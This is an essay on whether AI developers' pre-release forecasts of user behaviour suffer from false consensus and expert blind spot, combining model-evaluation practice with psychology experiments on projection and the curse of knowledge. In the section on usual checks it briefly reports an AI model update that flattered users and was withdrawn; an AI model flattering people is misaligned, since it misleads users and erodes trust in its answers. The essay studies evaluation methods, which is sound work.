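# False consensus among AI developers when they predict how deployed models will be used

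## What do developers predict before a release, and how can the predictions be checked?

Before a company releases a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, its developers test it. They cannot try everything that people might type, so they choose which uses, misuses and harms to test for, based on what they expect users to do. Two biases known from psychology could distort these expectations. The first is the false consensus effect, which psychologists have measured in experiments since the 1970s. People who make a choice or hold a view tend to estimate that it is more common than other people estimate it to be. The second is the expert blind spot, which means that experts often fail to see what is hard, unknown or not obvious to people without their expertise. Hardly anyone has measured either bias directly in AI developers. A wrong forecast does not prove that developers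 had one of these biases, because they may have lacked data or time, or people's habits may have changed after the release.

Suppose a company wants to add a health feature to its chatbot. Six employees, two of them doctors, have two weeks to write 500 test prompts. They write 350 questions about common illnesses, each giving the patient's age, symptoms and medicines in full. They also write 100 prompts that a poisoner might send and 50 about suicide. The model handles 96% of the prompts well, and the company releases the feature. Two months later, the records of real conversations differ from the test prompts. People attach a file of their blood test and ask whether the results are bad. They leave out medicines they are embarrassed about. A surprising number want help with a letter to an insurer.

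Nobody on that team wrote down a prediction that users would describe their symptoms completely, but the 350 questions implied it. The doctors may have written the questions the way they would ask them. Or they may have known that patients ramble, and left the rambling out because a question with half the facts missing has no single right answer to grade against. The main difficulty in this subject is that the prompts look the same either way, so we can't tell from them what the doctors expected of users.

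### Three forecasts in one decision

Before a release, developers predict what people will use a feature for, how some will misuse it, and how often the model will fail. To predict use, they guess the usage distribution, which is the share of all conversations that each kind of request makes up. To predict misuse, they guess what a much smaller group of people want, how much those people know, and how long they will keep trying. To predict failure, they estimate its prevalence, such as the number of failures per 100,000 conversations.

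Simple arithmetic connects them. If s is the share of conversations of one kind and f is the model's failure rate on that kind, then

prevalence = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

with one term for every kind of request. Suppose questions about doses make up 2% of conversations and the model gets 1 in 200 of them wrong. Dosing errors then turn up in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. If the true share is 6%, the figure is 30, though the model is no worse than it was in the tests. The failure rate itself moves with the users too, because a model that does well on a full description may do badly on half of one.

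### Tests as implied forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an industry paper, reports that most pre-release tests give little evidence about how often a failure will occur. Numerical forecasts are rare, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with that model, includes one. Staff took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. From this they estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, before any other safeguards are applied. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and was still piloting this use of it in March 2026.

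Other predictions are implicit in a developer's choice of method. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model thinks least before it answers, in order to cover the great majority of usage. This choice assumes that most people use those settings. The GPT-5.4 test for gender bias contains more than 600 prompts that staff picked to be ten times harder than ordinary traffic, and OpenAI divides the result by ten to get the difference it expects in practice. The factor of ten is a round-number prediction of how users' requests will compare with the test prompts.

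Readers usually have to infer the forecast from the test, and the forecast can matter a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios written by doctors to three language models from 2024, and then to 1,298 people in Britain. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

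*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) splits that fall into three steps. The score drops from 95% to 83% when the questions are in patients' words instead of doctors', and to 64% when the conversation runs over several turns. It drops another 30 points when the person, rather than the model, decides what is wrong. The paper notes that the size of each step depends partly on the order of the steps, and this is a single study of models that companies have since replaced. Still, anyone who had read the 95% as a forecast for patients would have been wrong at every step. The experiment doesn't show why a developer might read it that way, because the doctors were setting a task for a study, not guessing how patients type.

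Which of two models is better can depend on a forecast about users. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for missing information much less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 was more precise when the message already contained enough context, but weaker when something might be missing. The better choice therefore depends on how many people leave out information, and the people who assembled the conversations set that proportion in advance.

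### The usual checks and what they take for granted

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, describes how it reviews a model. The review includes fixed test sets, hands-on trials by staff, red-teaming and small trials with live users.

OpenAI treats a model's scores on fixed test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. This works if users ask for roughly what the sets contain. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) checks this for climate science. It compares ClimaQA, a test set of about 3,100 graduate-level questions, with about 6,100 questions that people had put to chatbots. Looking up a fact accounted for about 60% of the test set, roughly 40 percentage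 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. The difference remained when the comparison covered only questions about atmospheric science.

ClimaQA would be a poor forecast of use. But language models generated its questions from textbooks, so the gap between its questions and real ones can hardly come from question-writers who thought the public shared their curiosity. Liu and colleagues mention that real questions are hard to use in tests because they are open-ended and reference answers to them are hard to get in bulk. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds that most public test sets also favour code, mathematics and factual recall over tasks such as fixing the tone of a text, and notes that the technical tasks may be easier to score automatically.

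Developers also run staff trials, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers who have internalized the company's rules for how a model should behave, and they rely partly on judgement and taste. This check depends more openly than the others on projection, the use of one's own choices, views or habits as evidence about other people's. Projection can be sensible, because a reply that annoys a designer may well annoy everyone. In the GPT-4o case, some of these testers sensed that something was off even though the metrics looked fine. Projection helps less with requests that the designer would never think of making.

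Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them. The team works from a threat model, which describes the risks and what an attacker knows and can do. A team that assumes a patient, skilled attacker is predicting how the model will be misused, and may never try what a bored fifteen-year-old would type. In 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A threat model focused on attackers leaves out well-meaning people who trust a wrong answer, unless someone thinks to add them.

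In a small live trial, or A/B test, some users get the new model, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. Staff can observe users instead of imagining them, but they still have to assume that the small group resembles the rest and choose what to measure. Ratings reflect only what users notice, so a soothing but wrong answer from the invented health feature would probably get a thumbs-up.

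### Usage logs

After the release, the company can see what people did by checking its usage logs, which record what users typed and what the model did in reply. Outsiders see only what the company publishes from these logs, which is often little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on openness and found that usage and its effects were among the subjects they disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

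Developers use software to classify chats, partly so that strangers don't have to read them. For its public Signals data, OpenAI samples 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month. A language model assigns each message one of about two dozen labels, using the conversation before it as context. Because the unit is the message, a person who chats all day counts more than one who asks a single question. Anthropic's tool Clio draws its topics from the conversations instead of a fixed list. *Clio* (2024) explains that a model extracts the topic of each conversation, an algorithm groups similar ones, and a further step arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Fixed labels make one month comparable with the next, but grouping is more likely to reveal a use that nobody had listed.

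Both approaches lose detail. OpenAI's scheme has one label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and the published tables combine it with tutoring and brainstorming under "Practical Guidance". The invented health team could not learn from those tables how many people ask about doses. OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures to protect privacy. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio drops groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, so its results can omit a rare kind of misuse.

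Published data on ChatGPT use leave out many people and some kinds of conversation. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, and the company warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. According to OpenAI's February description of the project (2026), the data also exclude users with a declared age under 18 and those who opted out of having their data used for training. A separate OpenAI analysis, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, omits banned users, who presumably include some of the people a forecast of misuse is about. The main ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues leaves out Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files, so the health team could not have used it to check a prediction about uploaded blood tests.

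Logs also don't record what users do after the chat ends. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, yet the participants named one about half as often. Someone reading the logs would have seen the right answer but could not have known that the user did not use it. Raman and colleagues want behavioural studies and randomised trials for questions about what users do with an answer, because conversation data alone cannot settle them.

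### When a gap between tests and logs is an error

A model can fail 20% of its safety tests and 0.05% of real conversations without its developers having made a mistake, because the tests may not be meant to predict ordinary use. Williams and colleagues distinguish stress-testing a model in situations that hardly ever arise from estimating how often it will misbehave in use, two purposes that developers tend to mix. OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning, and adds that the results of its tests on teenagers' safety are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use.

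Representative traffic cannot replace the stress tests, because a sample seldom includes rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a one in ten chance of containing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's own simulations at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

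A mismatch between rates in testing and in deployment is therefore a forecasting error only if somebody used the test to estimate a rate. Deciding what to stress-test also involves a looser kind of forecast. A serious misuse that appears in the logs but that no red-teamer had considered is a forecasting miss, even if it occurs in only one case in a million.

Williams and colleagues make forecasts checkable by fixing their list of misbehaviours and their automated graders before release, and running the same graders on real traffic afterwards. They then check whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates came. The health team could similarly write down its predictions that 2% of conversations will concern doses, that nine users in ten will list their medicines, and that 10 conversations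 in 100,000 will contain a dosing error. It would also have to arrange beforehand to keep the records needed to check these predictions, since *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover once a system is running. A wrong prediction would still not show that the team had assumed users would behave like its own members. To test that, each member would also have to note how they would use the feature themselves, so that someone could see whether the errors lean towards the members' own expected use.

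## When is it a mistake to judge other people by yourself?

Psychologists have long asked people both what they would do and what they think others would do. In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam also expected more cheating from other students. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports that more than a hundred studies had found a link of this kind by the 1990s. The link can reflect a mistake, but it can also reflect good reasoning, because people resemble each other.

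### Four stories at Stanford

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the effect its name. In the study, each of 320 Stanford undergraduates read one of four short stories, 80 students to a story. In one, a man asks you as you leave your local supermarket whether you like shopping there, and you say that you do. He then tells you that a crew has filmed you, and asks you to sign a release so that the supermarket can use the film in a television commercial. The students first guessed what percentage of their peers would sign, then said whether they would sign themselves. Of the 80 who read this story, 53 said they would. Those 53 guessed on average that 75.6% of their peers would sign, while the 27 who would refuse guessed on average that 57.3% would.

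In the other stories, the choices were whether to write a term paper alone or share one grade with two classmates, whether to pay a $20 speeding fine or contest a badly filled-in ticket, and whether to give the space programme more money or less.

| Choice | Share who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
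| Write the paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the fine by post | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut space spending | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |
| Average | 58% | 65.7% | 48.5% | 17.2 |

The gap compares two groups' guesses with each other, not with the true figure. Students who wanted to write the paper alone underestimated how many agreed with them, guessing 67.4% when the figure was 80%. Those who opposed the space cut were almost exactly right in guessing that 61% would vote as they did, since 60% did. Both stories still show the effect, because each group gave a higher estimate for its own choice than the other group gave for that choice.

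Suppose one employee at the invented health company would upload a blood test herself and guesses that 30% of users will. A colleague who would never do so guesses 10%. Their guesses show the false consensus effect, but if 45% of users then upload one, both guesses were too low. So a team can have the bias and still underestimate how many users will do what some of its members would do themselves.

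Ross and colleagues worried that people might answer differently when nothing was at stake, so they asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". On average, those who agreed guessed that 62% of students would agree, and those who refused guessed 33%.

The effect was less consistent when they asked about 34 traits, views and habits. The gap was in the expected direction for 32 of them, but none of the differences for everyday activities, such as watching television or playing tennis, was statistically significant. That matters for forecasts of chatbot use, which are largely forecasts of habits. However, a later study did find the effect in shopping. Nelson (2014), in *You know what's on our shopping list*, asked 397 people whether they had bought each of 18 products on their last trip to the supermarket, and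 how many others had. Buyers gave a higher estimate than non-buyers for every product.

In 1985 Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the effect from 23 studies. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that the pooled effect was moderate in size and depended on how many choices the participants had to make. It was also relatively small when people were guessing about a very broad population, as a company with users everywhere does. Klein and colleagues repeated the work of Ross and colleagues in *Many Labs 2* (2018), and the replication record lists the outcome as a success.

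The wording of the question can change or even reverse the result. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking or having lacked money for food in the past year. Some estimated how many Americans had each characteristic, some how many did not, and some both. People who had lacked money for food seemed to think the problem was rarer than other people did when they estimated how many Americans had experienced it, but more common than other people did when they estimated how many had not.

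Galesic and colleagues suggest that people answer by recalling their acquaintances but forget some of them, so they underestimate the size of whichever group the question names. Gaps in people's guesses about the country correlated strongly with gaps in what they reported about their own social circles (r = .89). On this account, a developer's forecast could lean towards the developer's own habits without any self-centredness, because most of the people who come to mind are friends with similar habits.

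*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) offers another partial explanation: it found larger gaps on questions that leave more room for interpretation. "Will people ask it for medical advice?" is one such question. An employee who pictures a question about a rash and one who pictures a question about chemotherapy will give different answers, and each may be right about the question they had in mind.

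### Your own choice as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to the word "false" in "false consensus" in 1989. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates the argument with a bag of red and blue chips. Two people each draw one chip to estimate what share are blue. If one draws a blue chip and the other a red one, their estimates should differ. If one chip didn't change their estimates, neither would a second or a third, and they could draw 100,000 chips and learn nothing. Dawes regards your own choice as one draw from the group you belong to, no less informative than anyone else's.

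How far apart should the two estimates be? That depends on what the two people believed before they drew, which statisticians call their prior. Take the simplest case, a uniform prior, in which every possible share p of blue chips from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a blue draw, each possible share becomes more or less likely in proportion to p, so a bag with 80% blue chips is now twice as likely as one with 40%. The average of p under the new weights is

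∫ p · p dp ÷ ∫ p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After a red draw the same calculation gives 1/3. The general rule, which Krueger and Clement take from Dawes, is that someone who has seen k "yes" answers among n people should estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Two reasonable people who know only their own choice should therefore differ by 33 percentage points. The Stanford students differed by 17, so by this standard they gave their own choices too little weight.

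The standard is generous, though, since the students knew other students. Suppose you also know what m other people would do, and count yourself as one more. The rule then gives a gap of 1/(m + 3) between the estimates of someone who says yes and someone who says no. With three other people, the gap is about 17 points, very close to the average in the four stories. With twenty, it is about 4. An undergraduate who had spent two years at Stanford presumably knew more than three other students well enough to learn from them what students are like, but may never have seen a supermarket ask anyone to appear in a commercial.

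The "Repent" board produced a gap of 40 points. Even a gap that large could be rational for someone who started out believing that either nearly everyone would agree or nearly everyone would refuse. We can't tell from the gap on a single question whether people projected too much unless we also know what they believed beforehand.

Dawes also uses a small example to show that projection improves accuracy on average. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions, and the same person disagrees with the other two both times. If all three guess that half the group said yes to each question, their average squared error is 1/36, or 0.028. If each person instead guesses 5/9 for a question they answered yes and 4/9 for one they answered no, the average falls to 2/81, or 0.025. The squared error drops to 0.012 for the two typical people but rises to 0.049 for the odd one out, who would have done better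 to ignore their own answers.

The case for projection therefore depends on being reasonably typical. Vanberg (2019) models this condition in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, where projection is rational when the traits behind people's choices come from a common distribution that nobody knows. In Vanberg's example, two tourists choose between two unfamiliar foods. If the first finds one more appealing, it makes sense to expect the second to prefer it too. The first tourist would have much less reason to expect the locals to prefer it, because they grew up eating both.

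In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked participants to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average peer in graduate school, or their own spouse. Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected their own attitudes too much, compared with 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes, partly because they were poor at finding and using other information about the people they were predicting.

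Dawes adds that the business students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers' answers, so a student who liked something should, if anything, have lowered their estimate of how many consumers liked it. An engineer predicting how other engineers will use a coding assistant may therefore have good reason to start from their own habits, but could go badly wrong by doing the same for a health chatbot for pensioners.

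### Measuring the excess

Krueger and Clement separated excessive projection from reasonable projection by asking each person many questions. For example, suppose 70% of people like film actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D. Someone who likes A, B and C but not D assumes that most people agree, and guesses that 80% like each of A, B and C, and that 20% like D. These guesses are too high by 10, 10 and 50 percentage points for A, B and C, and too low by 10 for D.

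The errors are higher for the actors this person likes. The correlation between liking an actor (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the error is .66, on a scale from −1 to 1. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation of this kind a truly false consensus effect.

Now suppose the same person had guessed 60% for A, B and C and 40% for D. These guesses also follow the person's own tastes perfectly, and they rank the actors as before. But the errors are now −10, −10, +30 and +10, and their correlation with the likes is −.17, which means that this time the person has projected slightly too little.

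A person scores zero when their errors are no higher for the things they chose than for the things they rejected, so someone can project a great deal and still score zero. This answers much of Dawes's objection. Anyone who draws the unusual chip will be misled on that one question, but over many questions a person who gives their own answers the right weight will be misled about equally in both directions.

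Krueger and Clement asked 122 undergraduates at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of people would agree with it. The students' guesses correlated with their own answers at .35 on average. The errors in those guesses also correlated with their own answers, at .16, which showed that they had projected their answers onto other people too much. Warning the students about this bias did not remove it, and neither did showing them the right figure after each guess.

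Projection nevertheless accounted for almost all of the accuracy in the students' guesses. Their estimates correlated with the true percentages at only .07, and this fell to almost nothing once Krueger and Clement statistically removed the students' own answers. The students were right to start from themselves, but Brown undergraduates were not very typical of American adults. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the statements a student agreed with were about 6 points more popular than the ones the student rejected. But students who agreed with a statement guessed 9 to 13 points higher on average than those who did not, depending on the instructions.

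The students also did not know how typical they were. Those with unusual answers projected just as much as those with common ones (the correlation between typicality and projection was .003). As a result, the least typical students tended to have the largest bias. I would worry most about this finding if it carried over to a company, because unusual employees would then be no more cautious than ordinary ones when they generalise from themselves.

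A stricter test is whether people give their own choice more weight than a stranger's. Krueger and Clement had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and guess how many people agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. After twenty strangers had agreed, a student's own choice should have shifted the estimate by only about 4 points, but students who would have worn the sign guessed 67% and students who would have refused guessed 52%. Both figures should have been above 90%. Some of this shortfall was unrelated to the students' own choices, because other students who imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row also guessed too low, at 84% instead of 95%.

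Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, got a different answer when they paid people for accuracy. Students in Bonn took part in anonymous groups of four. Each started with €10 and could choose to hold a lottery that took €2 from every group member and gave €10 to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned €15 for an exact answer.

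Some students saw how many people in their own group had chosen a lottery. They gave their own choice less weight than the other members' choices, the opposite of a false consensus effect. Other students saw only how much money they now had, from which they could have worked out the number. For example, someone who had chosen a lottery and ended up with €16 must have won one of two, so exactly one other person had chosen it. In every one of these groups, the estimates leaned towards people's own choices. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that this happens because people fail to process information that takes a little effort to extract, not because they are egocentric. If they are right, a developer might ignore data on last year's users in a report but notice it in a chart on the first slide of a presentation.

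### Fifty colleagues who agree

Companies seldom leave a forecast to one person, and averaging many people's guesses can cancel out much of their bias. In Nelson's shopping survey, people who had bought laundry detergent guessed that 69% of the others had too, while those who hadn't bought it guessed 29%. The actual figure was 42%, and the average of the two guesses, weighted by the number of people in each group, was about 46%. Across all 18 products, the average guesses correlated with the actual percentages at .95.

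This worked because Nelson's participants were guessing about each other, so the crowd contained buyers and non-buyers in the right proportions. If the crowd had contained only detergent buyers, the average guess would have been 69%, no matter how large the crowd was.

Colleagues resemble that room more than they resemble the survey. They may have studied the same subjects, and they talk to each other all day. Statisticians describe such overlap with an effective sample size, the number of independent people who would give as much information as the group does:

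effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of colleagues and r is the correlation between any two colleagues' answers. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which shrinks in proportion to n when the answers are independent and shrinks less when they are positively correlated. Fifty colleagues count as fifty people if r is 0, but as only one person if r is 1.

If we assume r = 0.5 for illustration, the fifty developers count as 50/25.5, or about two. Hiring more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is two here. At r = 0.1, the fifty would count as between eight and nine.

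Suppose all fifty developers on a team say they would list every medicine they take when asking the chatbot about a symptom. If they were fifty independent users, Dawes's rule would estimate that 51/52 of users, or 98%, would do the same. If they count as only two independent users, the estimate is 3/4, or 75%. A team that concludes from its own agreement that nearly everyone will list their medicines has treated one shared habit as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

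Even the 75% figure assumes that the team is an imperfect sample of users, and that its shared quirks could push the estimate either up or down. If the team comes from a different population, the estimate will tend to be wrong in one direction. Suppose 90% of the kind of people the company hires would list all their medicines, but only 40% of users do. A survey of six employees might produce a figure near 40% by luck, but a survey of five thousand would produce one close to 90%, and the company would be very confident in a number 50 points too high. A survey of two randomly chosen users would give only a rough estimate, but if it were repeated many times, the estimates would average about 40%.

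## Does expertise make people worse at predicting users?

The people who build a chatbot know more about it than almost anyone who will use it. This can give them an expert blind spot, which economists call the curse of knowledge, even if their tastes and habits are ordinary. Experiments have found the blind spot in students and teachers. When researchers recently scored experts' predictions about AI users, the experts' main mistake seems to have been underestimating the users.

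### Wanting the same and knowing the same

Suppose the invented health feature reads only the first page of an attached file. All six employees know this because they built it, so they trim their test files to one page without thinking. After the release, a man attaches a six-page report with a worrying result on page four, and the chatbot tells him everything looks normal. The employees had assumed that users would know about the limit too, an error called the expert blind spot.

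The same employees might also like short answers with no words of comfort, and set the chatbot to write that way because they expect most users to like it too. The false consensus effect can produce this kind of mistake about what people want.

In a meeting, a colleague who likes some comfort could object to the short answers. But nobody in the room could discover the problem with the six-page report by imagining how they would use the feature, because they all know about the limit. This shared knowledge also makes the blind spot harder to measure. Krueger and Clement could compare a student's errors on statements the student agreed with and statements the student rejected. If everyone on a team knows every relevant fact about the product, a researcher has to find people who don't in order to make a comparison.

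Some forecasts could result from either mistake. A doctor who lists every medicine in her test questions may assume that patients are as thorough as she is, or she may not realize that a patient would see no reason to mention a heartburn tablet.

Both mistakes can also occur together. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes Grossman's 1990 comparison of six English teachers. All six knew literature well, but only three had trained as teachers. When choosing readings for an imaginary class of ninth-graders (about age 14), the untrained teachers took 72% from the literary canon. The trained teachers took 22% from it and chose the rest from books written for teenagers. Grossman's explanation was that the untrained teachers expected students to know and care as much about literature as they remembered doing themselves. Six teachers are too few to rule out chance, but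 a developer who loves the product could easily make both mistakes.

### Guessing what other students had guessed

To show that knowledge itself causes the errors, an experiment has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) made this comparison using the earnings of eight real but little-known companies. First, 51 Wharton business students read an investors' report on each company, with its earnings per share up to 1979, and predicted its earnings for 1980. They received a dollar for each prediction within 10% of the actual figure.

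Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They had to guess the first group's average prediction, and they also earned money for coming within 10%, so they had good reason to ignore the 1980 figure. Their guesses were still biased towards it.

One of the reports suggests how this happens. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. This remark stands out only because it explains the $3.66, a number the first group had never seen. A reader who already knows that number may therefore think the remark gave the answer away.

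Camerer and colleagues measure the bias with a weight, w:

guess about the uninformed = w × (what the informed know) + (1 − w) × (what the uninformed actually predict)

Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 and the true figure was $4.00. A student who has seen the $4.00 and guesses that the first group said $3.40 has a w of 0.4. The value of w is 0 for someone who ignores the extra information and 1 for someone who assumes that everyone has it. If 30% of users know that the health feature reads only one page, and the employees, who all know it, guess that 65% do, the employees' w is (65 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 0.5.

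The study's most useful comparison is with 31 students who had not seen the 1980 earnings. They also guessed the first group's predictions, and their guesses scattered randomly around the correct answers. Students could therefore predict other students without bias unless they had learned one extra number. I know of no equally clean comparison for AI developers, and one would be hard to arrange because nobody can build a model without learning about it.

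Informed students who learned the correct answer after every company were no less biased than those who did not. Trading appeared to help. Eighteen students, in two markets of nine, bought and sold certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction, and their own guesses showed about half as much bias as those of students working alone. However, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The students who worked alone also came from a different university, so trading may not explain all of the difference.

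Camerer and colleagues think trading reduced the bias because the less biased traders were slightly more active, making about 56% of the bids, offers and trades. Traders also had a fair idea of how they ranked against the others, at least when asked after the experiment. A product meeting may increase the bias if the people who know the product best do most of the talking.

The curse of knowledge affects memory too. People who know how something turned out tend to believe they expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Camerer and colleagues point out that this makes feedback less useful, because the gap between the prediction and the outcome looks smaller than it was. If the health team read the usage logs before recalling its forecast, it might sincerely remember expecting all those letters to insurers.

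They also expect the bias to affect prices. A seller who can see that a product is excellent may charge too much for buyers who can't. An AI company could likewise overestimate how many people will switch to a better model if the improvement is obvious to its engineers but hard to notice in an ordinary conversation.

### Which problems do learners find hard?

In 1999, Pamela Hinds asked people with different levels of experience to predict how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to the blog of OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, people with more expertise underestimated the time by more. The blog is weak evidence of what Hinds found, and the studies of teachers are a better guide. Hinds also tested ways to correct the predictions.

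The studies of algebra teaching began with a ranking task. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali report that 105 teachers ranked six kinds of problem by how hard their students would find them. The problems were either arithmetic or algebra, and each appeared as an equation, as an equation written out in words, or as a story. For example, the equation 4x + 10 = 50 can appear as a story in which four tickets and a $10 booking fee cost $50 and the student has to find the price of a ticket.

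In the study, ninth-graders who had finished a year of algebra solved more than half of the problems in words but fewer than 30% of the equations. The 39 high-school teachers had expected algebra story problems to be the hardest, because students would have to translate them into equations before solving them. But many students can solve a story problem without an equation. If four tickets plus a $10 fee cost $50, they can subtract the fee and divide what is left by four, or try a few ticket prices until one works.

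The high-school teachers' ranking had no relation to how the students did. The 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, came close to the right order. Their ranking's agreement with the students' results was .733 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to putting 13 of the 15 pairs of problems in the right order.

Mathematical knowledge may not explain this difference, because middle-school teachers also teach younger students, who often solve problems without equations. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, partly avoided this difficulty by studying 48 trainee teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems. This held regardless of the trainees' programme or what they planned to teach.

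Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the study with 40 trainees and again found that those who knew more algebra more often expected students to manage equations before word problems. But one trainee Lo interviewed had done well on the algebra test and still expected students to manage word problems first.

These trainees were wrong about learners, and those who knew more mathematics were more likely to hold the wrong view. Nathan and Petrosino doubted that the trainees' judging learners by themselves fully explained the error. According to Lo, they argued that people who are good at mathematics find an equation and a story problem with the same numbers about equally easy, so trainees who relied only on their own experience would have ranked the two as about equally hard.

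Textbooks may be part of the explanation. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, found that teachers' and education researchers' predictions closely matched a view implicit in textbooks. People who have studied more mathematics have presumably spent more years with such books, so they could have absorbed a false belief about learners from them. Similarly, an AI developer who has worked for years with test sets full of exam questions may come to expect exam questions from users, even if they would never ask a chatbot one themselves.

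### Teachers who did the sums first

In a Freiburg study, *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, Hellmann and Nückles (2013) looked for projection more directly by having teachers solve the problems themselves. They gave ten tasks to 34 trainees and to 13 teachers with an average of almost 13 years' experience. After each task, the teachers rated how hard they had found it, then estimated how many pupils in an imaginary ninth-grade class of 30 would solve it. Hellmann and Nückles compared these estimates with the results of 54 real ninth-graders.

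The teachers' estimates followed their own sense of difficulty much more closely than they followed the pupils' results. This was true of both trainees and experienced teachers, and we would expect it if they were judging pupils by how hard they found the tasks themselves. But this is weaker evidence than Krueger and Clement's measure provides, because tasks that teachers find hard may well be hard for pupils too. A stricter test would be whether each teacher overestimated pupils most on the tasks that teacher had found easiest.

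Part of the study comes close to that test. Each kind of task came in an ordinary version and in one designed to help beginners, for instance by breaking the solution into steps or placing each number next to the part of the diagram it described. Pupils solved 44% of the ordinary tasks and 51% of the helpful ones. The trainees, who found the helpful versions slightly harder themselves, expected pupils to solve 60% and 58%, overestimating them by 16 points on the ordinary tasks and 7 on the helpful ones.

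The trainees didn't see any benefit in the help, presumably because they didn't need it. A similar mistake at the health company could be serious. An employee who always lists her medicines would find the chatbot asking about them every time tiresome, and might remove the question that many users need most.

The experienced teachers did better. They overestimated the pupils by about 6 points on the ordinary tasks and were almost exactly right on the helpful ones, and neither error was statistically significant. They solved about as many of the tasks as the trainees did, so knowing less mathematics doesn't explain their smaller errors. Years of watching pupils get stuck may have taught them how much to lower their estimates. This explanation is tentative, because there were only 13 experienced teachers and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

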